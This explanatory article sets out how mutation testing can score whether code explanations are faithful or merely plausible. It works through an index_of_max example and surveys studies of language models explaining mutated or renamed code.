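# Mutation testing of code explanations: telling faithful explanations from merely plausible ones

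## What makes a code explanation faithful, and what mutation testing measures

A code explanation describes in ordinary language what a program, or part of one, does. Programmers write explanations as comments and documentation, but much code has none. In *Round-Trip Mutation Testing*, Hamidi, Richter and colleagues (2026) found that only 34.2% of the functions in five open-source Python projects had a description. Large language models can now explain almost any program, but their explanations, which usually read well, may be wrong.

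An explanation of a program can be false, or it can be true but tell the reader little because it is equally true of many programs that behave differently. Mutation testing detects the second fault once someone has ruled out the first. An evaluator makes copies of the program, deliberately changes each one, usually slightly, and checks whether the explanation is still true of it. Software engineers developed the technique in the 1970s to grade tests, and the classical theory and experiments behind it concern tests.

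The example here is a short Python function that takes a non-empty list of whole numbers, `xs`. Python counts list positions from 0.

```python
def index_of_max(xs):
    best = 0
    for i in range(1, len(xs)):
        if xs[i] > xs[best]:
            best = i
    return best
```

The variable `best` holds the position of the largest value found so far. It starts at 0, `i` runs from 1 to the end of the list, and `best` becomes `i` whenever the value at `i` is strictly greater than the value at `best`. Ties therefore go to the earliest position. In the list 3, 7, 7, 2, the 7 at position 1 is greater than 3, so `best` becomes 1. The second 7 is not strictly greater than the first, and 2 is smaller, so the function returns 1.

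### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation of code is *plausible* if a reader would find it convincing, whether or not it is true of the program. It is *faithful* if its claims are true of what the program does. "Returns the largest value in the list" is a plausible explanation of this function because it is short and roughly agrees with the function's name, and because the code does look for a largest value. It is not faithful, because for 3, 7, 7, 2 the function returns the position 1, not the value 7.

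The terms "faithful" and "plausible" come from research on explaining neural networks. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) defined plausibility as how convincing an interpretation is to people and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process, and they complained that many researchers conflated the two. One of their examples is a system with an added component trained to imitate explanations written by people. Its explanations will sound human, but nothing in the training ties them to how the model reached its decision. They thought a plausible but unfaithful explanation might be the worst outcome when a court relies on a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the explanation for the model's real reasons.

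They also argued that people cannot judge an explanation's faithfulness by inspecting it. Anyone who understood the model well enough to judge this would not need the explanation, so human ratings measure plausibility. Researchers cannot observe the model's reasoning directly, so they rely on assumptions about it, such as that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way.

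With code, much of this difficulty goes away. The thing to explain is the program's behaviour, meaning its output for each input, which anyone with a computer can observe by running the program. A person who could not have written `index_of_max` can still run it on 3, 7, 7, 2 and see that it returns 1, when "returns the largest value" had led them to expect 7. Comparing the explanation with the run measures its truth, while the person's general impression of it would still measure plausibility. However, behaviour cannot settle claims about method. "Scans the list from left to right" is true of the code above, but a program that scanned from right to left and updated `best` on ties would return the same answer for every list.

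Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, examined a case where no such direct check is available. A natural language autoencoder consists of two trained models. One turns a language model's internal state, a long list of numbers, into an English description, and the other tries to rebuild the numbers from that description. Training rewards an accurate rebuild. Šekrst and Geld argue that a description can carry enough information to identify the state and still be wrong about what the state does. A code explanation could have the same defect if an evaluator only tested whether it helped someone pick the right program from a set. The evaluator therefore has to run a truth check, which tests whether the explanation is true of the original program, before counting any mutants.

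### Mutation testing of software

A test suite is a set of inputs with the correct result for each. A correct program passes both thorough and thin suites, so a developer learns very little about a suite from a pass. Mutation testing grades the suite by running it on deliberately altered versions of the program.

The differences come from mutation operators, which are fixed rules for changing code. *Fault-Based Testing* (2007), a textbook chapter, lists operators for C, such as replacing one comparison sign with another, swapping one constant for another, or deleting a statement. Each application of a rule produces one mutant. The developer first confirms that the original program passes the suite, then runs every mutant on the same inputs. If a mutant's result differs from the original's on at least one input, the suite has killed it; otherwise, the mutant has survived.

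In `index_of_max`, a mutation operator for comparison signs can turn `>` into `>=`. The mutant updates `best` on ties, so it returns the last position of the largest value, which is 2 for the list 3, 7, 7, 2. If the suite's only test uses the list 3, 7, 2, both programs return 1 and the mutant survives. This shows the developer that the suite never tests a tie for the largest value, and adding such a test kills the mutant.

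The mutation score is the share of mutants that the test suite kills, leaving out equivalent mutants, which no test can kill because they behave exactly like the original on every input. DeMillo (1980), in *Mutation Analysis as a Tool for Software Quality Assurance*, defined the score this way for a commercial setting in which a vendor gives the software and its tests to an impartial evaluator, and the customer sees the evaluation before deciding whether to accept the software. *Fault-Based Testing* gives a small example, a program that converts line endings between Unix, DOS and Macintosh files. A suite of seven tests kills one of four mutants, which is 25%, or 33% after one equivalent mutant is removed. Another test, a file with mixed line endings, should have killed one of the surviving mutants but unexpectedly did not, because the original program failed on that file in the same way.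 One of the chapter's authors had been using the program regularly and believed it was correct. Mutants show where the tests are weak, but they are compared with the original program even where it is faulty. Explanations are also judged against the program as written, so a faithful explanation of a faulty program describes the fault.

Two assumptions connect small artificial changes with real mistakes. *An Analysis and Survey of the Development of Mutation Testing* (Jia and Harman, 2011) traces both to a 1978 paper by DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward. The competent programmer hypothesis is that programmers write programs close to the correct one, so real faults resemble a few small changes. The coupling effect is that tests that catch all the simple errors will also catch nearly all the complex ones.

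A fair amount of evidence supports the second assumption. In experiments by Offutt that Jia and Harman report, tests written to kill all single-change mutants also killed over 99% of mutants with two or three changes. DeMillo describes an experiment on six Cobol programs, each with tests that killed every non-equivalent single-change mutant. The experimenters combined the changes into 50,000 random pairs per program, and only seven non-equivalent double mutants survived across all six programs.

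The coupling effect does not always hold, however. In *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation to Test the Functional Correctness of Programs*, Budd, DeMillo and colleagues (1980) studied decision tables, which are simple programs made of yes/no conditions and the actions that follow from them. They proved that the effect holds for these tables under certain assumptions, mainly that no two rules trigger the same set of actions. Without that assumption, it can fail. They give an example of two tables over four conditions that agree on eight test inputs but differ on at least one other input. Those eight inputs kill every mutant of the first table.

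### Putting the explanation in place of the tests

Budd and colleagues described their method of developing test data as "eliminating the alternatives" close to the program. An explanation can also eliminate alternatives. A reader who learns that `index_of_max` returns the earliest position of the largest value can rule out the `>=` mutant without running anything. The explanation therefore replaces the test suite, and it kills a mutant when it is false of that mutant.

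In ordinary mutation testing, a computer checks whether a test result differs. Mutation testing of explanations instead needs a judge, meaning the person, model or procedure that decides whether the explanation is true of a given program. The judge's task is easy for the mutants in the table, because the first returns the last position of the largest value and the second returns the earliest position of the smallest.

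| Explanation | Original | Mutant with `>=` | Mutant with `<` |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Returns a position in the list" | true | true | true |
| "Returns the position of a largest value" | true | true | false |
| "Returns the earliest position of the largest value" | true | false | false |
| "Returns the largest value in the list" | false | not counted | not counted |

The last explanation fails the truth check, so it does not matter whether it is true of the mutants. The first passes it but is also true of both mutants, including one that looks for the opposite of what the original looks for. If an explanation is also true of a non-equivalent mutant, the pair is a wrong fit.

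Wrong programs that fit a description can arise without anyone deliberately creating them. Hamidi and colleagues asked a language model to describe programs and then write new programs from the descriptions, in order to obtain mutants for grading tests. One of the original programs turns a line of text into a code comment and adds a space in front of the text unless it begins with a space or one of certain punctuation marks. The model's description was broadly accurate but did not specify which marks, and the program written from it checks for different ones.

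### What an explanation allows

The table can be put more exactly by treating programs and explanations as sets. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SpecRL*, do this for formal specifications, which are statements about a program in a notation precise enough for a computer to check. A behaviour is a pair, an input and an output. Write P for the set of pairs that the program produces and E for the set of pairs that the explanation allows. Then:

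- the explanation is true of the program when P ⊆ E, so that everything the program does is among the things allowed;
- it is fully specific when E ⊆ P, so that it allows nothing else.

Huang and colleagues call the two properties soundness and completeness. A mutant with behaviours M is a wrong fit when M ⊆ E but M ≠ P. If E = P, there can be no wrong fits, because every non-equivalent mutant produces at least one pair outside P.

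The sets are small enough to count if `index_of_max` is confined to lists of three numbers, each of them 0, 1 or 2. There are 27 such lists, so the program has 27 input-output pairs. "Returns a position in the list" allows three outputs for every list, or 81 pairs. "Returns the position of a largest value" allows 42, and the 15 extra pairs all come from lists with ties. "Returns the earliest position of the largest value" allows only the program's 27. The gap is far wider when one counts whole functions. About 7.6 trillion different functions on these 27 lists return a position in the list, 13,824 return the position of a largest value, and one returns the earliest. The first explanation is therefore true but nearly useless. A programmer can use it to rule out outputs such as 7 or −1, but not to predict which valid position the function will return.

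Specifications can have the same weakness. Huang and colleagues work in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier that proves whether a program meets its specification. The specification `ensures true` places no constraint on the output, so the verifier accepts any program. They also show two subtler weaknesses, using a method that should return the largest value in an array, or −1 if the array is empty. If the specification only requires the result to be no smaller than any element, the method could return 100 for 3, 1, 4, 1, 5. If the specification applies only to non-empty arrays, the method could return anything for an empty one. Explanations in English can likewise make too loose a claim about the output or cover only some inputs.

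A narrow scope also shows how far the two assumptions of mutation testing carry over to explanations. The competent programmer hypothesis has no direct counterpart, since nobody is looking for a programmer's slip. Instead, the mutants have to resemble the other programs a reader might wrongly imagine from the explanation. The coupling effect does have a counterpart, namely that an explanation false of all the small mutants is also false of larger departures. The explanation "For lists of up to three numbers, returns the earliest position of the largest value" is true of `index_of_max` and false of every mutant that replaces `>` with another comparison sign, because a list of two numbers is enough to expose each of them. But it is also true of a program that looks at only the first three numbers. A test suite made up of short lists would miss that program too, but Offutt and DeMillo measured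 how often tests miss such programs and found that it was rare. Their figures do not establish how often an explanation that is false of every small mutant would still be true of a program that behaves quite differently.

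## How an explanation is scored against mutants

A wrong fit shows the evaluator one thing that an explanation leaves open. To compare explanations, the evaluator has to count wrong fits over a whole set of mutants, in the same way each time:

1. Ask the judge whether the explanation is true of the original program. If it is false, stop and record a failed truth check.
2. Apply mutation operators to the program to make mutants.
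3. Remove every mutant that behaves exactly like the original. Where several mutants behave exactly like each other, keep one of them.
4. Ask the judge whether the explanation is true of each remaining mutant.
5. Report the share of these mutants of which the explanation is false, and list the wrong fits with a distinguishing input for each.

Jia and Harman describe developers running mutants only after the original program passes its tests, and repairing the program if it fails. When an explanation fails the truth check, the writer has to repair the explanation, not the program.

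An explanation *rejects* a mutant when it is false of that mutant. Let M be the set of mutants left after step 3 and W the set of wrong fits among them. The rejection rate is then

R = 1 − |W| / |M|

where the bars mean "the number of". An explanation that fails the truth check has no rejection rate at all.

### Five mutants of one function

| Mutant | Change to `index_of_max` | What the mutant returns |
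|---|---|---|
| m1 | `>` becomes `>=` | the last position of the largest value |
| m2 | `>` becomes `<` | the earliest position of the smallest value |
| m3 | `return best` becomes `return xs[best]` | the largest value itself |
| m4 | the loop starts at 0 instead of 1 | the same as the original |
| m5 | the loop stops one number early | the earliest position of the largest value, ignoring the last number |

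Mutant m4 is equivalent to the original program because its extra pass through the loop compares the number at position 0 with itself, and no number is strictly greater than itself. That leaves four mutants to judge.

| Explanation | Original | m1 | m2 | m3 | m5 | Rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Returns a position in the list" | true | true | true | false | true | 1 of 4 |
| "Returns the position of a largest value" | true | true | false | false | false | 3 of 4 |
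| "Returns the earliest position of the largest value" | true | false | false | false | false | 4 of 4 |
| "Returns the last position of the largest value" | false | true | false | false | false | none |

A writer can use the list of wrong fits to improve an explanation. "Returns the position of a largest value" has one wrong fit, m1, which differs from the original only when values tie. Adding the word "earliest" specifies which position is returned in a tie.

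Whether m3 should count depends on what the reader already knows. *Beyond Correctness* (Jiang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) studies documentation for functions in ACL2, a system for proving theorems about programs. It compares a function only with alternatives that accept the same inputs and return the declared type of result, because anyone who uses the function can already see both. If `index_of_max` were declared to return a valid position, m3 would violate that declaration and be excluded. The explanation "Returns a position in the list" would then reject none of the three remaining mutants.

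Such empty statements are common. Jiang and colleagues asked three language models for properties of 150 functions, and for about a third of the functions the models produced properties that ACL2 could prove from the declared interface alone. One example is that the result of `implode` is no longer than its input. `implode` returns a string, and ACL2's length measure gives 0 for any string, so the property would hold for every function that returns a string.

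Jiang and colleagues also point out that finding one alternative for which a statement is false proves that the statement rules something out, but no finite number of wrong alternatives that fit the statement can prove that it rules out nothing. A finite search was still informative in their experiment, which tested the properties on new changes of a different kind from the alternatives in the search. Of the properties that were false for at least one alternative, 64.8% detected a new change, compared with 15.3% of those for which the search found no such alternative.

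### Why truth is a gate

The explanation "Returns the last position of the largest value" is false of the program and of three of the four mutants. The true explanation, "Returns the position of a largest value", is also false of three mutants, so an evaluator who looked only at the mutants could not tell the two apart.

Adding a point for truth to the score does not solve the problem. Suppose an explanation earns one point for being true of the original and one for each mutant it rejects, for a maximum of five points with four mutants. The false explanation about the last position earns three points, and the true "Returns a position in the list" earns two. "Returns the length of the list" is false of the original and all four mutants, so it earns four points, the same score as "Returns the position of a largest value".

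If truth carried at least half the total weight, no false explanation could outscore a true one. But false explanations would still earn credit for rejecting mutants, which can put a worse one ahead of a better one. For example, "Returns the length of the list" is wrong for every list, yet it rejects more mutants than the explanation about the last position, which is right for every list without a tie for the largest value. Rejecting a mutant is only a merit in an explanation that is true of the original, so the truth check has to be a gate that an explanation must pass before its rejections count.

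A strict gate penalizes long explanations, since one error in ten sentences fails the whole text. Scoring each sentence separately, as Jiang and colleagues do, avoids this because a false sentence loses only its own credit. The evaluator can still report how specific the true sentences are, but should also report how many sentences failed, because readers will see those too.

### The same two numbers for formal specifications

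Researchers who evaluate formal specifications also measure truth and specificity separately. In *Can LLMs Reason About Program Semantics?*, Le-Cong, Le and Murray (2025) asked language models to write specifications for 700 Java programs. A verifier checked each specification against the original program and against mutants. Their completeness rate is the share of mutants that fail verification. On 20 specifications that people also rated, it averaged 0.91 for those rated complete and 0.77 for the rest.

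Misu, Lopes and colleagues (2026), in *Spec-Harness*, change the outputs instead of the code. They take correct input-output pairs and alter each output in up to five ways. They then measure the share of correct outputs that a specification allows and the share of altered outputs that it rules out. A specification that allows everything scores 1 on the first measure and 0 on the second. Of 14,934 specifications that a verifier had accepted, only 35.6% reached 0.75 on both measures.

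The completeness rate has to be read together with the verifier's acceptance rate, even when a specification must pass the verifier before it is scored for completeness. In Le-Cong and colleagues' results, CodeLlama-34B had the highest completeness rate, 100%, but the verifier accepted only 0.1% of its specifications. Only accepted specifications have a completeness rate, as Misu and colleagues note, so the 100% was based on one program out of 700. With two worked examples in the prompt, the model's acceptance rate rose to 5.3% and its completeness rate fell to 60.3%, so judging by completeness alone would make the improved model look worse.

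Misu and colleagues also show how careless counting distorts the rate. They made 33 mutants of a Java method that swaps upper and lower case. An exact specification scored 0.94, the maximum possible because two of the mutants were equivalent. A specification that constrains nothing scored 0.09 instead of zero. The verifier had failed to prove an unrelated range check in some of the mutated code, and the completeness rate counts every failed verification as a detection. In a sample of 55 specifications, only 27% of detections came from a specification that ruled out the mutant's result, and 32% were timeouts.

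A judge of English explanations may also be unable to decide, for instance because the wording is ambiguous. Counting "cannot tell" as "false" would reward vague writing. Misu and colleagues exclude undecided cases from both the numerator and the denominator, and the same rule suits explanations as long as the evaluator reports how many cases were undecided.

### Redundant mutants

Step 3 removes duplicates because they distort the rate. *Mutation Analysis* (2022) points out that when a test input kills N identical mutants, the score counts a single achievement N times. The same happens with explanations. Writing the comparison in `index_of_max` as `xs[best] > xs[i]`, or as `not xs[i] >= xs[best]`, gives two more programs that behave exactly like m2. If the evaluator leaves them in, "Returns the position of a largest value" rejects five of six mutants and its rate rises from 75% to 83%. If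 the evaluator leaves in two extra copies of m1 instead, the same explanation's rate falls to 50%.

Mutants can also be redundant without being identical. *Mutation Testing Advances* (Papadakis, Kintis and colleagues, 2017) describes subsumed mutants, which die whenever certain other mutants die and so inflate the score without making it harder to reach. *Cerebro* (2021) corrects for this with the subsuming mutation score, which excludes them.

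This remedy suits explanations less well. Among the three true explanations in the table, any that rejects m1 also rejects m2, m3 and m5. The subsuming score would therefore keep only m1, and "Returns a position in the list" and "Returns the position of a largest value" would both score zero, though the second is far more useful. Which mutants are subsumed also depends on which explanations the evaluator compares. "Returns 0 if all the numbers are equal" is true of the original and of m2 but false of m1, so if it were added to the comparison, m2 would no longer be subsumed. Removing an exact duplicate still loses nothing, because any claim about behaviour is either true of both mutants or false of both.

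Making only one mutant per line of code takes less work. *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?* (2021) supports this rule for tests, because it found that in more than 90% of lines with several mutants, the tests killed either all of them or none. However, the system in that study uses mutants to draw developers' attention to a line, not to compute a score. In `index_of_max`, m1 and m2 change the same line, and the explanation "Returns the position of a largest value" is true of one and false of the other. With one mutant per line, the explanation's score would depend on which of the two the evaluator kept.

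### How many mutants are enough

Every judgement costs a person's time or a call to a model, so an evaluator may make all the mutants and judge a random sample. The rate then has a sampling error. The usual formula for the standard error with n mutants is

SE = √(R(1 − R) / n)

and R ± 1.96 × SE gives a 95% interval.

In *How Hard Does Mutation Analysis Have to Be, Anyway?*, Gopinath, Alipour and colleagues calculated how many mutants are needed to estimate a test suite's mutation score. Keeping the error within one percentage point takes at most 9,604 mutants, whatever the size of the program. With 1,000 mutants, the error is within ±7 points under a conservative bound that holds for any distribution, and they observed errors of about ±2 points in 158 Java projects.

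Explanations of short functions rarely have 1,000 distinct mutants, and the usual formula fails for small samples. If four out of four mutants are rejected, it gives a standard error of zero, as if the result were certain, and if three out of four are rejected, it gives an interval that extends to 117%. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested the formula on simulated evaluations and found that even with 100 items, its nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, which dates from 1927 and stays between 0 and 100%.

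| Mutants rejected | Rejection rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 4 | 25% | 5% to 70% |
| 3 of 4 | 75% | 30% to 95% |
| 4 of 4 | 100% | 51% to 100% |
| 15 of 20 | 75% | 53% to 89% |
| 75 of 100 | 75% | 66% to 82% |

These intervals describe how far the sampled rate might be from the rate over the full pool of mutants. If the evaluator judges every mutant in the pool, there is no sampling error, but a different set of mutation operators could still give a different rate.

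Two explanations can sometimes be compared even when the intervals around their scores are wide. For example, a function that returns the earliest position of the largest value also returns a position of the largest value. The more exact explanation therefore rejects every mutant that the looser one rejects, whatever the set of mutants, so ranking the two requires no statistics. When neither explanation implies the other, the evaluator should judge both on the same mutants and analyse the differences mutant by mutant.

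If an evaluator averages results over 20 functions with ten mutants each, the 200 results are not independent, because a vague explanation tends to fit many mutants of its own function. Bowyer and colleagues discuss the same problem in reading tests with several questions on each passage. The standard remedy is to account for the correlation within each group in the standard error, but in their simulations this also gave intervals that were too narrow when there were few items. They prefer a Bayesian model that treats the groups explicitly.

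### Equal weights or weights by behaviour

The rejection rate counts every mutant equally. An evaluator could instead weight each mutant by how much its behaviour differs from the original's. One measure of this difference is the *semantic size* of a fault, which *A Semantic Model of Program Faults* (Offutt and Hayes, 1995) defines as the share of inputs for which the output is wrong.

Of the 27 lists of three whole numbers from 0 to 2, m1 gives a different output from the original on 12, m2 on 24, m3 on 20 and m5 on 5, for a total of 61. "Returns the position of a largest value" rejects m2, m3 and m5, so weighting each mutant by its count raises the explanation's rate from 75% to 49/61, or 80%. The rate for "Returns a position in the list" rises from 25% to 33%.

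An advantage of weighting is that equivalent mutants drop out of the score, because their semantic size is zero. An evaluator who failed to notice that m4 was equivalent could include it without affecting the score. Mutants that differ from the original code only on very rare inputs count for very little.

The disadvantage is that the weights depend on the choice of inputs. Changing `>` to `>=` makes a large difference here only because three numbers between 0 and 2 often tie. If the numbers were drawn from a range of a million, ties would be very rare, m1 would have almost no weight, and an explanation that omitted the rule for ties would score close to 100%. Such weights are reasonable for estimating how often a reader would predict the wrong output, but a poor choice if the reader wants the explanation because of the rare cases. Offutt and Hayes argue that semantically small mutants are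 more valuable for testing because they are harder to kill and lead to stronger tests. Equal weights are the better default for explanations too, with the semantic size given beside each wrong fit so that readers can decide whether the gap matters.

### Explaining each variant afresh

An evaluator can also use this setup, in which the explanation stays fixed while the program varies, to grade the judge. Li and Shin (2024), in *Mutation-based Consistency Testing for Evaluating the Code Understanding Capability of LLMs*, took descriptions and correct programs from a collection of programming problems and asked a language model whether each pair matched. If the model said yes, they mutated the program and asked again. The score is the percentage of mutants that the model calls inconsistent with the description. An evaluator of explanations trusts the judge and grades the text, but Li and Shin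 trust the description and grade the model, so a loose description lowers the model's score unfairly. For example, a model that calls m1 consistent with "Returns the position of a largest value" is right, but the procedure would count its answer as a mistake.

Khatib, Vasilescu and colleagues (2026), in *Using Mutation-Analysis to Examine an LLM's Ability to Summarize Code*, vary the explanation as well as the code. They give a language model the prompt "Explain the following code snippet in plain English", first with the original program and then, in a new session, with the mutant. People compare the two explanations, and the model passes if they can identify the change in the code from the explanations alone. GPT-4 passed for about half of the mutants of human-written programs.

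A model can fail by writing a summary that is false or one that is too imprecise to reveal the mutation. Khatib and colleagues changed a sorting function so that it checked for a length below 1 instead of above 1, but the new summary still said "greater than 1", which was false. They also changed a search function so that it no longer returned its result. The summaries from before and after this change did not state what the function returned at that point, and they treat both as accurate but too imprecise.

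This design measures whether a model responds to what the code does, while the fixed design measures a single explanation, whoever wrote it. The results can differ in either direction. Suppose a model guesses from the name `index_of_max` and writes "Returns the earliest position of the largest value" for every variant. Its explanation of the original is true and rejects all four mutants, yet the model fails on all four when it has to explain them afresh. Another model might write "Returns the position of a largest value" for the original and "Returns the last position of the largest value" for m1. It passes on m1 because its explanation changed to match the code. But its first explanation also fits m1, and a programmer who reads only that one will not know what happens in a tie.

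## What happens when models explain a mutated program

Khatib and colleagues ran three experiments in which a model wrote a new explanation for each variant. The detection rate is the share of mutants for which a person could identify the change from the explanations of the original and the mutant.

### From single functions to multi-threaded systems

The first experiment used 12 programs that Khatib and colleagues had written with GPT-4's help and edited by hand. There were three each of single functions, single classes (a class bundles data with the functions that work on it), systems of several classes, and multi-threaded programs, in which parts of the code run at the same time. Each program had 27 mutants, 324 in total. Each mutation changed a statement, a value or a decision (a condition that determines which code runs next) in the first, middle or last third of the program.

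GPT-4's detection rate fell from 76.5% for single functions to 33.3% for single classes, 28.4% for systems of several classes and 17.3% for multi-threaded programs. Two of the researchers independently classified all 324 results and agreed on 96.6%. Their Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and has a maximum of 1, was 0.928, so inconsistent judging does not explain the fall.

Complexity may not be the whole explanation either, because the more complex programs were also longer. The median length was 60 lines where GPT-4's explanations revealed the change and 116 lines where they did not. The prompt was the same throughout, and a summary of ordinary length has less room for any one line of a long program. Khatib and colleagues report p < 0.001 for the effect of complexity, but this overstates the evidence. Their test treats the 324 mutants as independent, although the 27 mutants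 of each program share whatever makes that program hard to explain, and there were only three programs at each level of complexity.

The position of a mutation made no significant difference (p = 0.89), even though language models tend to overlook material in the middle of long inputs. The type of change also made no significant difference overall (p = 0.38), but there was some variation within each kind of program. In single-class programs, GPT-4 revealed 48% of changed values but only 19% of changed decisions. In systems of several classes, it revealed 48% of changed values but only 15% of changed statements. Each of these percentages is based on 27 mutants.

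### Human-written programs and a newer model

For the second experiment, Khatib and colleagues picked 50 programs at random from Less Basic Python Problems. Contributors to this collection wrote the problems from scratch or took them from non-public sources, so that models were unlikely to have seen them in training. The researchers made three mutants of each program, one with a changed statement, one with a changed decision and one with a changed value. In the third experiment, GPT-5.2 explained the same 50 programs and 150 mutants.

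| Change | GPT-4 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | 46% | 76% |
| Decision | 44% | 88% |
| Value | 58% | 92% |
| All 150 mutants | 49.3% | 85.3% |

GPT-4 did better on the human-written programs than on the synthetic programs as a whole, where its rate was 38.9%. But most of the human-written programs are single functions, and on synthetic single functions its rate was 76.5%. GPT-4 helped write the synthetic ones, which may have made them easier for it to explain. The human-written problems are also deliberately harder than those in older collections.

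GPT-5.2 missed 22 mutants, 12 of which had a changed statement. In more than 48% of the cases it detected, its explanation described the code as wrong, with words such as "bug" or "incorrect". Khatib and colleagues note that the model may have recognised a departure from a standard algorithm without reasoning deeply about the code. If so, its detection rate could be lower on code that has no standard version, such as code that calculates one company's discounts.

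One person classified all the results of the second and third experiments. Khatib and colleagues argue that any bias would affect both models equally, but that only holds if the models write in similar ways, because the change is easier to find when an explanation calls a line a bug. Even so, a lenient or strict annotator could not account for a gap of 36 points. A more serious limitation is that GPT-5.2 explained only short programs, in response to a single prompt. Khatib and colleagues did not run it on the multi-threaded programs that GPT-4 had explained badly. Stronger models than GPT-5.2 have since appeared, and they would probably score higher than 85.3% on functions this short.

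### Vague explanations and false ones

For some of the mutants that GPT-4 missed, its explanation was too vague but not false, as with the search function that no longer returned its result. The false explanations described behavior of the original program that the mutant no longer had.

One false explanation was of merge sort, which combines sorted lists by stepping through them with indices. Khatib and colleagues deleted a line that moves an index forward, `j += 1`, but GPT-4 still wrote that the code increments the index.

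Another example involved a hash map, which stores items in slots and normally grows when it becomes too full. The original code divided the number of items by the number of slots and checked whether the result exceeded 0.7. The mutant multiplied them instead. With one item and 16 slots, the original computes about 0.06 and the mutant computes 16, so the mutant exceeds the threshold as soon as the map contains anything. GPT-4's explanation of the mutant still described the calculation as "size divided by capacity".

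Text inside a program can mislead a model in the same way. One function printed customers' names and wallet balances. The mutant printed the contents of their shopping carts but kept the label "Wallet: ", and GPT-4 wrote that the function lists wallet balances.

Vague and false explanations both count as failures in the detection rate, although a short summary may be right to omit a detail. GPT-4's detection rate of 49.3% therefore does not mean that half its explanations were false. An evaluator can tell vague explanations from false ones by applying the truth check to the mutant's own explanation. For example, m2 is the mutant of `index_of_max` that returns the earliest position of the smallest value. "Returns a position in the list" passes the check because it is true of m2, though vague, while "Returns the position of the largest value" fails because it is false.

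### Names as clues to behaviour

Khatib and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 relied on names and familiar code patterns. Both can mislead a model about a mutant, which behaves differently from the original but keeps its names and most of its structure. For example, m2 is still called `index_of_max` although it looks for the smallest value. If a model explains m2 wrongly, the evaluator cannot tell whether the name or the familiar loop misled it. Renaming experiments can separate the two causes because they change the names without changing the behaviour.

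In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) found that parameter names could mislead Gemma-3-27B about what a function returns. The function, `randomNum(max, min)`, multiplies a random number between 0 and 1 by `max`, rounds down and adds `min`. For `randomNum(10, 2)`, the rounded product lies between 0 and 9, so the function returns a number from 2 to 11. Gemma misstated the range in 26 of 30 attempts, claiming for instance that it ran from 2 to 9, as the names suggest. With the parameters renamed `a` and `b`, it made the mistake once in 30 attempts. The names `upper` and `lower` also triggered the error, but `multiplier` and `offset` did not.

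In *When Names Disappear*, Le, Pham and colleagues (2025) ran a larger test of the effect of removing names. They replaced the names in two collections of programs with uninformative ones and asked four models to summarise the original and renamed versions. The collections were ClassEval, which consists of Python classes with long, descriptive names, and LiveCodeBench, which consists of programming-contest solutions whose median variable name is about two characters long. GPT-4o graded the summaries from 0 to 100.

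| Model | Classes, original names | Classes, renamed | Contest code, original names | Contest code, renamed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.3 | 58.7 | 73.4 | 70.1 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 87.2 | 72.1 | 87.7 | 82.1 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 87.7 | 76.7 | 83.6 | 78.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 86.2 | 66.4 | 77.5 | 78.2 |

Scores fell much more for the classes than for contest code, which had few informative names to lose and whose algorithms are often recognisable without them. GPT-4o recognised one class as the game Minesweeper when it had its original names, but after the renaming it described the updates to a grid line by line. The lower scores show how much the models had learned about a program's purpose from its names, where programmers often record it. They don't necessarily mean the explanations were false, since a line-by-line description can be entirely true.

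Misleading names can draw a model towards a false description. Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) showed models the same code with its own names, with placeholders such as `func0` and `var0`, or with names borrowed from an unrelated piece of code. The models then had to choose between the correct description and the description of the code that had supplied the borrowed names. GPT-4o-mini chose correctly 99% of the time with the original names, 99% with placeholders and 76% with borrowed names. Llama 3 70B scored 99%, 99% and 73%. Both could identify the right description from the code alone, but the borrowed names sometimes misled them. GPT-3.5-turbo fell from 93% with the original names to 81% with placeholders and 52% with borrowed names, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

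When the models wrote their own summaries, names borrowed from unrelated code made the wording more like a description of that code, though the summaries stayed closer to the correct description. This evidence is weaker because Shen and colleagues scored summaries by their word overlap with a human-written description, which is a weak test of whether a summary is true. GPT-3.5-turbo scored 15.0 both for intact code with placeholders and for code whose words and symbols were in random order. The function's own name seems to matter most, since replacing it alone lowered the score more than replacing a parameter or a variable did.

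Le and colleagues also asked models to predict programs' outputs, a task in which names should not matter. Accuracy usually fell after renaming, but the names' meaning accounts for only part of the drop. On contest code, Llama 4 Maverick's accuracy fell from 80.2% to 75.5% with misleading names, and to 56.4% with names that were hard to tell apart, such as long rows of similar-looking characters. The other three models also did worse with the look-alike names than with the misleading ones, probably because they mixed up the variables.

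When Le and colleagues gave the contest programs new inputs, Llama 4 Maverick sometimes returned the output for the old input. It did so for nine samples with their original names and three with misleading names. The familiar names apparently helped it recall an answer from its training data.

Models do not always rely on names. Shen and colleagues chose 317 variables whose type, such as number or text, was clear from the surrounding code, and asked three models to identify the type. Replacing the variable's name with a placeholder or a misleading name changed accuracy by at most 3.2 percentage points, and no change was statistically significant. Names seem to matter more when the question is about the purpose of a whole function, which no single line of code reveals. Warning the models that names might be wrong, and telling them to replace the names before answering, reduced the damage to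 summaries but did not eliminate it.

The models in these experiments are now old, and there is little evidence on newer ones. *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (2026), a case study on Claude Opus 4.6, reports that the model kept wrong but plausible names when it reconstructed deliberately obscured code. However, a model can keep a bad name and still describe the code's behaviour correctly.

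People rely on names too. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (Le, Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) compared small models with 50 computer science undergraduates on predicting the outputs of short functions. Misleading names lowered the beginners' accuracy from 34% to 26% and one small reasoning model's from 64% to 52%. The most experienced students improved from 40% to 56%, perhaps because they read the code more closely, although with so few students the rise could be due to chance.

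### What the code does and what it should do

An explanation that describes the original program is wrong about the mutant, but it may still describe what the programmer wanted, which can be more useful to know if the code has a bug. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code*, asked for explanations of this kind in order to find bugs.

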